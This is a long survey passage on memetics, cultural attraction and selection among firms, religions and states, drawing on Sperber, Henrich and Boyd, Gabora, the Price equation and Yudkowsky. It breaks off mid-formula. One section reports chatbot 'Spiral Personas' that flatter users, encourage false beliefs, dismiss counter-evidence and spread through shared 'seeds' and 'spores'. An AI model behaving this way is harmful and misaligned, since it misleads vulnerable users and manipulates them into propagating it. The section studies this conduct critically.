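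Suppose the price of stamps triples. The managers of a mail-order firm would estimate the cost and cut their mailings, perhaps before losing any money. The letter's instruction to send five copies stays the same, and more readers throw it away. If a reader has changed "five" to "three", by mistake or to save on stamps, that version may become the most common. This adjustment happens only after many letters have failed, and only if someone happens to have made a suitable change. Nothing in the letter represents the price of stamps or compares three copies with five, so it meets none of List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Thinking of the letter as wanting to spread can still help a reader see why it contains a threat. A prankster might also rewrite the letter with foresight, but the aim would belong to the prankster rather than the letter.

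### Copying and rebuilding

*Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures* (Guttenberg and Rosa, 2021) describes a simulation in which memes arose among agents far simpler than people. Small neural networks on a grid sent their neighbours messages of thirty binary symbols. Each network picked one message from its memory and produced a new one, and a network was more likely to reproduce if others attended to its messages. The networks came to copy some messages very accurately, and new ones kept appearing. The messages had no effect on the networks' performance at a separate walking task. But Guttenberg and Rosa had given the networks a bias towards repeating what they received, and had tuned a setting to stop messages from decaying into noise. The simulation therefore shows what can happen once agents are good at copying, but doesn't establish whether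 people are good enough at it for the same to happen.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that people mostly aren't. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he set three conditions for B to be a replica of A:

- A must help to cause B.
- B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
- The process that produces B must get the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

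Contagious laughter meets the first two conditions but not the third. One person's laugh sets off another's, and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh. Sperber also imagines showing someone a drawing for a few seconds, asking for a copy from memory, then showing that copy to the next person, and so on. A random scribble soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star survives because each person recognises it as a star and draws the one he already knows how to draw. Sperber argues that memeticists, who would count the star as a successful meme because it stays the same, still need to explain why it does.

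He explains it by *cultural attraction*. When people reconstruct what they have seen or heard, the way human minds work and what people already know tend to make their versions drift towards certain forms, which he calls attractors. Psychologists can observe this in a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change through repeated reproduction. One of the chains in Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) began with a stylised Egyptian drawing of an owl. The owl became less and less recognisable, and eventually participants were drawing a cat. No picture of a cat had entered the chain from outside, so the participants must have supplied it.

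Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran a more exact test in 2007. Participants learned to predict the length of one bar on a screen from the length of another, and each participant's answers became the examples for the next. Some chains of participants began with a rule under which both lengths rose together, and others with an inverse rule, a curve or random pairs. By the ninth participant, nearly all the chains had arrived at the rule that both lengths rise together. Although each participant's answers helped to cause the next participant's, and late answers closely resembled one another, it was almost impossible to infer a chain's starting rule from its final one.

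Attraction doesn't fully explain how ideas spread. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) cites experimental evidence of both faithful, selection-like transmission and systematic distortion, and concludes that the balance depends on the kind of information. An urban legend may lose half its details and keep the rest intact, so that ABCDEF becomes ADE. This looks like selection among the parts of the story. If the listener fills the gaps, he has to use material he already has, and the process looks more like attraction, as with Sperber's star.

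The blog post *Daniel Dennett* (2013) reports that Sperber, responding to a lecture by Dennett in Paris in 2012, offered a truce in which "a meme is an attractor". The post rejects this because a meme is one of the variants that move towards an attractor, not the attractor itself. The difference matters to anyone who wants to get rid of an idea. A chain letter is gone once every copy has disappeared and nobody remembers it, but a belief that people readily rebuild from common fears can return without a surviving copy.

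### Adaptation without faithful copies

In 2002, the cultural evolution theorists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to Sperber, using three mathematical models to argue that his conclusions did not follow even if his premises were true.

The first model assumes strong attractors. If everyone who hears a story ends up telling one of two standard versions, the attractors have sorted a continuous range of stories into two distinct variants. Even weak selection, such as a slight tendency to learn from one sort of person more than another, can then determine which version takes over.

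In the second model, individuals copy badly but the population still preserves its knowledge. Suppose everyone in a large village ties a knot the same way, and a learner who watches somebody tie it mistakes it for a rival knot one time in five. If each learner copies one person, the original knot's share falls to 80 per cent in the next generation and 68 per cent in the one after, and keeps falling towards half. If each learner instead watches five people, misreading each as often as before, and adopts the knot that most of them seem to use, the share settles at about 85 per cent.

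In the third model, pupils may learn so poorly that most end up less skilled than their teacher. Skill can still build up over generations if a few pupils happen to surpass the teacher and the next generation learns from them.

This is a strong answer to the claim that inaccurate copying rules out adaptive cultural evolution, but it gives less support to the meme's-eye view. The learners in these models pay attention to majorities or to successful people, which often serves the learners' own interests, so the models give no special reason to adopt the meme's point of view. The two camps also remained fairly close after the reply. Writing with Nicolas Claidière in 2008, Sperber agreed with much of the work of Boyd and his collaborator Peter Richerson, and shared their aim of studying culture as a changing population.

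### Gabora: minds as the replicators

The psychologist Liane Gabora agrees with Sperber that ideas aren't replicators, but she thinks minds are. She starts from the mathematician John von Neumann, who held that a self-replicating system must both copy a code without interpreting it and interpret the same code as instructions for building a new system. Cells do both with DNA. Gabora (2004), in *Ideas are Not Replicators but Minds Are*, finds nothing like this in ideas. Village plans and musical scores don't produce more of themselves. An idea can keep its structure as it passes between people, but she compares this to radios picking up a signal.

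The chain letter comes closer to von Neumann's standard than most ideas do. Readers interpret it as an order to make copies, which few beliefs include so explicitly, and a photocopier duplicates it without interpreting it.

Gabora's own candidate is the worldview, a person's whole connected model of the world. She compares it to the molecules that, in one theory of the origin of life, reproduced as a set before there was a genetic code, because each one helped another to form. Memories and concepts bring one another to mind in a similar way. A child combines fragments passed on by a parent with others from teachers, friends and experience, forming a worldview that roughly resembles its sources. A child might learn "opposite" from a remark about day and night and later apply it to black and white. This copying is inaccurate, and whatever a person has learned or changed during life can pass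 to the next generation.

This explains some things that memeticists find awkward. In *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process*, Gabora and Aerts (2005) grant that people may pass on a recipe for goulash by plain imitation. But children also pick up racial prejudice from adults, though often nobody can point to the phrase or gesture that conveyed it. A worldview with dozens of contributors, however, has no clear line of descent. It is hard to say which worldviews are multiplying, so Gabora's account does little to explain why one creed grew while its rival shrank.

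She also rejects Henrich and Boyd's defence. In *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013), she insists that natural selection does require replicators. She adds that people's biases about whom to copy matter less to culture than the creative thinking that changes ideas as people retell them. The first point depends largely on how strictly one defines selection. The second is a factual question, and the answer could well differ between recipes and scientific theories.

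### Chatbot personas that spread through their users

Blackmore (2014), in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, wondered whether machines might come to copy, vary and select information without people. In a more recent case, people still did much of the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot users who reported that their AI had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name. Most used GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the reports multiplied from early April 2025. Lopez calls these AI characters Spiral Personas because they kept writing about spirals, recursion and self-awareness.

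Many of the users then posted the text online, sometimes until they wrote about little else. They circulated "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also saved "spores", records detailed enough for a particular persona to reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it spreads itself this way and also harms the user, for example by encouraging false beliefs. She leaves open whether the personas fell into this pattern by accident or pursued it as agents.

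She searched through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. In the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She also tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up published in March 2026, she reported that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights.

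This is enough to show that the pattern exists, but it is weak evidence about how common, harmful or self-spreading it is. Lopez could find only people who posted in public, and a search for people who post on behalf of chatbots is bound to turn up a lot of posting. She had few full transcripts, so she often couldn't tell whether the idea of posting came from the chatbot or the user. She says her data collection was not very organised. One commenter called her claim that most cases are parasitic "deeply unsupported". Another argued that no one can predict which personas will spread without knowing what the users believe and why they choose to post.

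When a seed produces a persona like the one that wrote it, Sperber's third condition counts this as copying only if the resemblance comes from the seed. The model might have produced much the same persona anyway. Lopez's follow-up suggests that this is so in many cases, since she found that GPT-4o would begin on spirals with little prompting and no seed. Conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude models also drifted towards spiritual themes. The Spiral Persona then looks more like Bartlett's cat than a chain letter. Spores are better candidates for true copying, because they carry details that a model couldn't supply on its own.

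Later studies offer explanations that need no replicator. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot's habit of agreeing can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. The effect persisted when the modelled chatbot could state only facts and when the user knew that it might flatter. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) supplies some of the private conversations that Lopez lacked, on themes including AI sentience, rituals and invented physics. In one, a user cited articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's "emergence", and the chatbot dismissed them. Such logs can show how one person comes to believe in a persona, but not that the persona spread to anyone else.

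Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology*, defends the evolutionary reading and makes it more precise. He argues that the replicator is the pattern of text and behaviour, which can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while belonging to a pattern whose spread harms users. He predicts that under strong selection the pattern would split into distinct strains, each suited to a different way of spreading or a different audience.

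Some of Douglas's readers think that GPT-4o was the main cause. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, a test that puts each model through twenty-turn conversations with a simulated user. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 flattered that user and escalated its delusions much less than GPT-4o did. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August but restored it within days after users protested. About half of the accounts that Lopez was tracking later stopped posting about spirals. The decline would fit either GPT-4o being responsible or a fad running out. Douglas's test could help to separate selection from both explanations. He wrote that if the personas still had the same look, behaviour and audience in late 2026, this would count against strong selection.

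## Whether institutions can evolve by natural selection

Chain letters multiply because readers copy them. Firms, churches and states rarely produce copies of themselves, and people usually establish new ones for their own reasons. Whether natural selection can still shape these institutions depends on what selection requires and how much of it they undergo.

### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the most widely cited answer. A population will evolve by natural selection, he argued, as long as it has:

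- *Variation*: individuals differ in form, functioning or behaviour.
- *Differences in fitness*: some kinds of individual survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- *Heredity*: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

Lewontin, a geneticist, left the means of inheritance open, so parents could pass on traits through genes or culture. Natural selection also doesn't require scarcity. If one strain of bacteria divides faster than another, it will become more common even when both have more food than they can use.

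Lewontin's third condition, that offspring inherit their parents' reproductive success, was too strict. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height then stops affecting reproduction. So offspring must inherit the trait, but not necessarily the success that came with it. Lewontin had already put the condition this way in a later version.

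Godfrey-Smith also treats heredity as comparative, so offspring need only be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random from the parents' generation. If he is right, Gabora was wrong to insist that selection needs replicators, and a new bank modelled loosely on an old one could inherit enough for selection to work on. Variation doesn't have to be random either. Selection can still act on firms whose founders designed them to succeed, though it may then explain less of what those firms are like.

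Organisations also don't share common generations, so counting offspring can be a misleading measure of their fitness. Suppose every congregation in one church splits into two after a year, while every congregation in another church does so after two years. Each congregation has two successors, but after ten years one congregation of the faster church has become 1,024 and one of the slower church has become 32. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar case, with dividing organisms, to show that standard summaries of natural selection rely on the unstated assumption that all individuals reproduce at the same time.

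### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, an American working on genetics in London, published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

In this equation, z is a measurable trait of an organisation, w is its fitness (the number of descendants it leaves), and w̄ is the average fitness.

- Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the effect of selection. The covariance is positive if organisations with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and zero if the trait and the number of descendants are unrelated. Dividing by w̄ compares each organisation with the average, so a trait gains nothing from a general boom.
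- E(wΔz)/w̄ is the effect of transmission. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its descendants. E is an average over all parents, and multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with more descendants.

Suppose half of all organisations have a certain practice (z = 1) and the rest do not (z = 0). Those with the practice leave an average of 1.2 daughter organisations each, the others leave 1.0, and the parents then close. Fitness (w) is the number of daughters, so average fitness is 1.1. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product, 0.6, minus the product of their averages, 0.55, which gives 0.05. Dividing this by average fitness gives about 0.045. If every daughter copied its parent perfectly, the practice would therefore spread from 50 per cent of organisations to about 54.5 per cent.

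Suppose the daughters of organisations with the practice lose it 10 per cent of the time. For those parents Δz is −0.1, and for the others it is zero. E(wΔz) is therefore 0.5 × 1.2 × −0.1 = −0.06, and dividing by 1.1 gives about −0.055. Copying errors remove about 5.5 percentage points, more than selection added, so the practice falls to about 49 per cent even though it helps every organisation that has it. The two effects would cancel if daughters lost the practice about 8.3 per cent of the time.

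The practice would not disappear, however. As it becomes rarer, an organisation that has it competes with more rivals that lack it, so its advantage over the average grows. If 10 per cent of daughter organisations lost the practice, the share of organisations with it would settle at 40 per cent. It would die out only if more than about one daughter in six lost it.

Transmission can also work in a practice's favour. If 12 per cent of the daughters of organisations without the practice took it up by imitating their neighbours, this would add back the 5.5 points. People who reform, imitate or redesign their organisations contribute to the transmission term, which in human affairs could easily be larger than the selection term. The equation is true of any population by arithmetic, so it can't show that selection matters in a given case unless someone measures both terms.

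### Yudkowsky's argument about corporations

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used Price's equation to argue that evolution does not explain how corporations work. Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about AI, was answering Perry Metzger. Metzger had written that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought that this left out the amount of pressure. His argument runs roughly as follows:

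1. A trait spreads by selection only if it goes with *relative* success in reproduction. A firm that saved its whole industry from ruin would help its rivals as much as itself, so its public spirit would not become more common.
2. Selection accumulates only as far as inheritance reaches. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble it, no more than four generations' worth of selection can build up.
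3. Corporations inherit little. Much of a firm's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive can't split in two when the company spins off a division. Cells copy DNA with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.
4. Complex adaptations take many generations. A gene that gives a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of taking over a population, and needs some 768 generations to do it. Only then can another gene that depends on it start to spread. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, they would have had ten generations at most.
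5. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but removal alone builds nothing. Stars that burn out quickly are also missing from the night sky, and nobody expects to find intricate machinery inside the remaining stars that keeps them burning.
6. The complex features of corporations must therefore come mainly from the people who design them. Bankruptcy only helps to choose between the designs.

This is a strong argument about complex design, but it doesn't show that selection among firms is unimportant. Yudkowsky grants that firms undergo selection. One reader of his essay pointed out that a single step can have dramatic results, as when one self-copying machine loses the circuit that makes it stop. Similarly, a bank that lends without checking whether borrowers can repay doesn't need an intricate design to take over a market during a boom.

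The third premise is the weakest, because it assumes that inheritance runs from a parent company to its spin-offs. Another reader observed that firms also copy successful ideas from unrelated firms. Someone replied that firms are often bad at copying. Few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, though W. Edwards Deming and others had urged it on them from the 1930s to the mid-1980s.

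### Routines, inertia and generalised Darwinism

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's *routines*, its regular ways of getting things done, to genes. An airline, for example, has a routine for turning an aircraft round between flights. Cleaners, fuellers and gate staff each know their own part, and newcomers learn by working beside them, so the routine can outlast any chief executive.

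In Nelson and Winter's models, firms keep their routines while profits are good enough and search for better ones when profits fall. Profitable firms also expand, so their routines account for more of the industry. One of their simulations roughly reproduced the growth of American output, wages and capital between 1909 and 1949. This shows that the mechanism could produce such a history, although other models can too. Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian" because firms pass on what they have learned. In Price's terms, the expansion of profitable firms is selection, while the search for better routines is part of transmission.

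Some firms copy routines very accurately. Intel, the chip maker, has long had a policy called Copy Exactly, under which engineers reproduce a proven production process in each new factory down to tiny details. This seems to answer Yudkowsky's point about chief executives, but selection can't favor one factory over another if they are identical. Yudkowsky notes that designers of self-copying machines could likewise prevent evolution by making every copy identical. Intel also still owns the new factories, so copying the routine hasn't produced new firms.

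Another difficulty is that managers can change a firm that is doing badly. If they could always do so quickly, we would learn little from bankruptcies about which kinds of firm work. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that most organisations can't change that fast, and that selection helps to explain why. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. This requires a structure that stays much the same from day to day, and such a structure is hard to change. Organisations that survive therefore tend to be rigid in their main goals, lines of authority and technology. When conditions change faster than they can adapt, new organisations replace them.

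What Hannan and Freeman called *structural inertia* keeps a firm's traits steady long enough to affect whether it survives, but it doesn't pass those traits on to new firms. Inertia alone therefore produces only the kind of weeding out in an industry that Yudkowsky compared to the death of stars. How often firms die and new ones replace them has to be measured.

Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen tried to combine such ideas in one theory in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). Their *generalised Darwinism* holds that variation, inheritance and selection can explain change in any suitable population, biological or social, even though the detailed mechanisms differ. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) describes how they use the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors, with habits, customs and laws as the replicators. The Stanford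 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an *interactor* as something that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. In Hodgson and Knudsen's theory, the interactors are institutions.

On this view, firms don't need offspring for selection to act on them. If firms that pay by commission grow faster, or if other firms imitate them, commission pay becomes more common. The theory therefore avoids much of Yudkowsky's third premise. But we can't infer how strong selection is among banks from a principle general enough to cover bacteria too, so his question about the amount of selection remains open.

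### More members or more groups

Suppose two congregations start with a hundred members each. One keeps all its converts and grows to a thousand members. The other sends out a small group to start a new congregation whenever it gets crowded, and over the same period it becomes five congregations of a hundred. The second congregation's way of life then has half as many followers as the first's, but five times as many congregations.

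The biologists John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler separated these two kinds of success in 1988. They used *multilevel selection 1* (MLS1) for the effect of belonging to a group on its members' fitness, and *multilevel selection 2* (MLS2) for differences in how readily groups die out or found new groups. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, developed the distinction in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). He holds that MLS1 can have lasting effects if groups of some kind keep re-forming, even when no group is the parent of another. MLS2, however, requires groups that produce offspring groups.

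The Hutterites, a Protestant community in North America that holds its property in common, are close to an example of MLS2. When a colony reaches about 150 people, it buys land elsewhere, and roughly half of its families leave to start a daughter colony under the same rules. The three colonies of the 1870s have grown to about five hundred.

When some groups outlast others, the groups' own traits may not be the reason. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha 2025) gives the example of grey squirrels that drive out red ones because each grey squirrel is better at finding food. The grey species outlasts the red as a side effect of competition between individual squirrels. Similarly, guilds of printers would outlast guilds of scribes if printers could undercut scribes everywhere, and the guilds' rules might play no part. If competition between members already explains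 why groups with a certain trait do better, there is no need to suppose selection between groups.

A trait can also come to serve a group even if it arose for other reasons. Priestly celibacy kept church property from passing to priests' children, which may have helped the Church to last, whether or not the bishops of 1139 intended this. According to Hermida and Okasha, such a by-product can become a real function of the group, but only if selection between groups has maintained it. Showing that celibacy has this function would therefore require evidence about rival churches and what happened to them.

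Many institutions succeed without producing new ones. Biologists distinguish selection by reproduction from selection by growth. In selection by growth, for example, one variety of aspen takes over a hillside because its clones spread faster. Nejad Kourki cites the biologist Daniel McShea, who thinks human societies evolve mostly by growing or lasting, because they seldom produce daughter societies. McShea admits this judgement is impressionistic. The philosopher Kim Sterelny similarly objects to counting migrants and extra births as a community's reproduction, since a large tree isn't fitter merely because it has more cells.

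The Catholic Church is a growing tree in this sense, because it has more than a billion members but is still one church. Its expansion brought many more people under its rules, which may matter more to them than anything else about the Church. But this expansion did not produce many separate Catholic Churches with slightly different rules, whose fates would show which rules worked best. The Church's thousands of dioceses and religious orders do vary, copy one another and sometimes disappear, so an institution that only grows can contain populations that evolve.

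### Survival without offspring

Some institutions might owe their traits to survival alone. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions from before 1520 that still existed in recognisable form. Around seventy of them were universities, so perhaps something about universities helps them last.

The theory of such cases comes from the debate over the Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis put forward in the 1970s. The hypothesis says that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. Most evolutionary biologists rejected it because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle, once a critic himself, proposed in 2014 that selection can work through survival alone. In a group of things that neither reproduce nor compete, some may occasionally change in ways that happen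 to make them more durable. Much later, an unusually high proportion of the survivors will have such changes. Things that last longer also have more time to acquire further ones.

Godfrey-Smith calls selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", and Hodgson and Knudsen use a separate term, *subset selection*, for selection that only removes members of a population. Hermida and Okasha are more receptive, accepting that survival alone can make a trait more common and keep it common, but they set two limits.

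One argument is that survival can't explain where a trait came from. In an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, all the children in a class are good at music. If the school admits only children who pass a music exam, the exam explains why the class contains musical children instead of others, but not how any of them learned to play. Likewise, the failure of badly governed universities might explain why the surviving old ones have sound charters, but not how anyone came to write a sound charter.

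The argument also needs a population. If a single thing survives, nobody can tell whether a trait saved it or it was just lucky. Hermida and Okasha compare this to tossing a coin once. A coin that lands heads may be biased, but a fair coin also lands heads half the time. Kerr's list has a related weakness because it leaves out everything that failed. To learn whether universities are unusually durable, we would need to know how many universities, guilds and monasteries people had founded by 1520.

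*The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025) also argues that filtering by survival does not make anything tend to become more durable. That requires some mechanism inside the system. Institutions often have one, since their members can notice a danger and change the rules.

*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson 2026) distinguishes selection by survival from *sequential selection*, in which a single system passes through one arrangement after another. Unstable arrangements soon collapse, so the system spends most of its time in stable ones. France has had more than a dozen constitutions since 1789, and the present one has lasted since 1958. Hermida and Okasha doubt that this process is selection, because the successive arrangements never exist side by side and nothing guarantees that the next will be better than the last. In France, improvement did not depend on luck alone, because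 the drafters of the 1958 constitution had watched governments fall every few months under the previous one and deliberately strengthened the president and the cabinet.

### Patterns that recruit new performers

Doolittle and the philosopher Austin Booth extended the idea of persistence with the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". Healthy people often have different species of gut bacteria that carry out much the same set of chemical reactions. If one species disappears, another that can do the same job may replace it, because the waste products it can live on are still there. Doolittle and Booth suggested that the pattern of reactions (the song) is a unit of selection in its own right, distinct from the bacteria (the singers) that carry it out.

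*Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle, 2025) describes a theory in which a pattern *recruits* organisms by promoting the evolution of genes and species that can carry out its steps. Patterns that do this well persist and recur more than others. A pattern has no offspring in the ordinary sense, because nobody could say which earlier performance was the parent of a later one.

Some non-person forces persist because an opening gives someone a reason to fill it, and this account fits them better than any theory about firms does. When police arrest a courier on a smuggling route, the price difference between the two countries remains, so somebody else soon takes the job, perhaps without ever having met the old courier. In a feud, killing an avenger gives his brother a reason to replace him. Both patterns can continue without anyone being persuaded to believe anything and without a founder who copies an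 earlier group.

The weak point in the idea that institutions evolve by natural selection is deciding what counts as one variant. Hermida and Okasha note that chemical cycles are hard to tell apart, so it is often unclear whether two of them are competing variants or parts of a larger whole. Smuggling raises the same problem. Two routes across a border may be rivals for the same customers, or one gang may use both so that it can switch when the police close one. Until researchers settle which is the case, they can't count the variants and find out which are spreading.

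A simpler explanation must also be ruled out. If a price difference draws in couriers, smuggling will recur wherever the difference exists, even if earlier smugglers had no influence on later ones. This is close to Sperber's idea of an attractor. The song theory adds to this explanation only where earlier performances help cause later ones, for instance when smugglers bribe a customs post and their successors find it already corrupt.

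### How much design each process can build

The difference between choosing a design and creating one can be roughly measured in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If half the organisations in a population leave no descendants in each generation, selection can contribute at most about one bit per generation. After ten generations, it could pick out one design in about a thousand.

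The Hutterites have grown from three colonies to five hundred, slightly more than seven doublings. Even if selection among colonies had been severe enough to supply one bit of information per doubling, the total would be only seven or eight bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a single page of colony rules contains about two thousand bits. People must have worked out nearly all of those rules by thinking, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

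Selection builds even less when organisations survive but don't reproduce. If there are 1,024 organisations and half of those remaining fail in each round, only one is left after ten rounds. Selection has then contributed about ten bits of information and can add no more. Founders can start new organisations, but these begin from nothing unless they copy the survivors. Reproduction is more powerful because it refills the population with variants of designs that survived earlier rounds.

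Growth has a similar limit. When one empire absorbs ten neighbours, its design spreads, but fewer designs remain to test. According to Nejad Kourki, McShea doubts that societies build complex adaptations through growth because growth does not try out many variants in parallel. A song could do better if people perform it often and small changes carry over from one performance to the next. How faithfully changes carry over is uncertain and probably varies a great deal between a smuggling route and a liturgy.

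Routines can accumulate more design than any of these, because people repeat them so often. A restaurant chain can try a new menu in fifty branches, see within a month where sales rise, and keep it there. Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important line between natural and artificial selection, so the fact that a manager chooses which menus to keep does not stop this from counting as natural selection. But because the manager defines success, the menus will come to suit the manager's aims, which may not match what would help the chain survive.

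Selection among whole institutions therefore mostly chooses between designs that people and small-scale trials have supplied. It adds little to the designs themselves, but its choices can have large effects. If a few bits of information decide whether most people live under states that conscript soldiers, those bits matter more than thousands of others in the army's regulations.

### Comparing firms, religions and states

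In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith replaced the yes-or-no question of whether something evolves by natural selection with a set of graded criteria. These include how faithful inheritance is, how much a population varies, how much one member's reproduction reduces that of others, and how much reproductive success depends on a member's own traits rather than luck or location. Populations that score high on all the criteria, such as most plants and animals, are *paradigm* cases and can build up complex adaptations. Populations that only roughly fit Lewontin's conditions are *marginal*. Godfrey-Smith also asks whether small changes in a trait have only small effects on fitness, but this is too hard to judge for institutions to include here.

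He adds three criteria for reproduction by things made of many parts. A *bottleneck* is a narrow stage, such as a seed, from which the new individual grows, so a change at that stage can affect everything that develops later. *Specialised reproduction* means that only some parts can produce a new whole, as egg and sperm cells do. *Integration* is the degree to which the parts depend on one another and work as a unit. The table applies these criteria to institutions, and its entries are rough judgements.

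| | Firms | Religions | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful inheritance | weak in spin-offs, strong between branches | strong for texts and rites | weak |
| Variation | great, among millions | great, among many thousands of congregations | moderate, among about two hundred |
| Competition to reproduce | strong within an industry | strong where people can choose | weak, since few states have offspring |
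| Success due to own traits | partly | partly | partly, but location matters a lot |
| Bottleneck | often a few founders | often a few missionaries or families | rare |
| Specialised reproduction | rare | missionaries, in some religions | almost none |
| Integration | high | high in colonies, low in loose movements | fairly high |

Religions that found new congregations come closest to the paradigm of evolution by natural selection. A small party leaves with a sacred text, a set of rites and a clear memory of how the old congregation did things, and everything in the new congregation develops from these. In religions where people mix practices from several temples and teachers, it may be impossible to say which congregation descends from which.

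Firms are harder to classify because branches and independent companies differ so much in how well they meet the conditions for natural selection. A chain's new branches closely copy existing ones and start small, but head office decides how many there will be and can change them all in a week. Independent companies compete much more freely, but a former employee who starts one may deliberately avoid everything she disliked about her old employer. Studying firms is probably more useful for understanding how routines evolve than how firms themselves do.

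States are the most marginal case. There are few of them, they last a long time, and most new ones begin when an empire breaks up or a colony gains independence, rather than when a successful state founds another. Their founders also borrow from many places. Doolittle quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all". Sexual reproduction avoids the problem because a child has only two parents and usually resembles them more than it resembles strangers. India's constitution of 1950 drew on British, American, Irish and Canadian models, among others. But one parent is fairly easy to identify, because a large part of the text came from the Government of India Act of 1935, which the British Parliament had passed to govern the colony.

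## Evidence of selection between groups, firms and communities

To measure selection among groups, researchers need records of which groups died out, grew or divided, and of how they differed beforehand. Such records are scarce. A custom can also spread between groups without such selection, when people copy their neighbours, move from one group to another, or work out a better rule.

*Cultural group selection* is cultural change that results when cultural traits lead some groups to survive, grow or attract imitators more than others. By this definition, copying a group because it is doing well counts as selection, but copying whatever is nearest or most fashionable does not. A custom can spread by conquest, which may kill or scatter the losers, or by imitation, which need not hurt anybody.

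### Clans that died out in New Guinea

Anthropologists reached parts of New Guinea early enough to ask people about wars they had fought before colonial rule. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used such records to examine whether groups died out often enough for selection between them to shape their customs. Peter Turchin summarises the figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18 per cent of clans died out in a 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. A clan typically died out when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

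Even at these rates, selection is slow. Suppose one clan in ten has a custom that completely protects it from dying out, while a sixth of the other clans die out each generation. If the surviving clans of both kinds divide to fill the gaps, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. To go from one clan in ten to nine in ten, the ratio must grow 81-fold, which takes about 24 generations, or 600 years. If the custom only halves the risk, from 20 per cent to 10, the same change takes more than 900 years. Soltis and his co-authors put the minimum for a single trait at 500 to 1,000 years. They concluded that selection between groups could not explain rapid cultural change and was too slow to justify assuming that most customs are good for the group.

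The study's main weakness is that the rate at which clans died out only limits how fast selection could work. Showing that selection did work would require evidence that clans with certain customs lost more often than clans without them. Bad luck, small numbers or poor land could have decided many of the wars. The records also covered few clans in each area, so one more or one fewer extinction could change a rate considerably. A reader of Turchin's post added that the Enga are reputed to be among the country's more fractious peoples, which makes them a poor guide to the rest.

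Turchin has a different objection, about scale. Clans within one people speak the same language and share most of their customs, so little culture is lost when a clan dies out. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which he takes as a sign that whole peoples rarely destroyed one another. The mountains and forests kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers each spread across thousands of kilometres and displaced earlier languages. In a 2020 paper with Thomas Currie and others, Turchin reported that over three thousand years, large societies in Africa and Eurasia were more common where farming was older and where the steppe was closer. The paper used distance from the steppe as a proxy for the intensity of war, but that distance would also affect trade and the spread of ideas. One commenter on the New Guinea post suggested that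 most states formed because there was already a state next door, which could be imitation or self-defence as easily as selection.

### How much do neighbouring groups differ?

Selection between groups needs groups that differ from one another. Geneticists measure this with *F*_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups, as opposed to between members of the same group. For two groups of equal size it is

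F_ST = (p₁ − p₂)² / 4p̄(1 − p̄)

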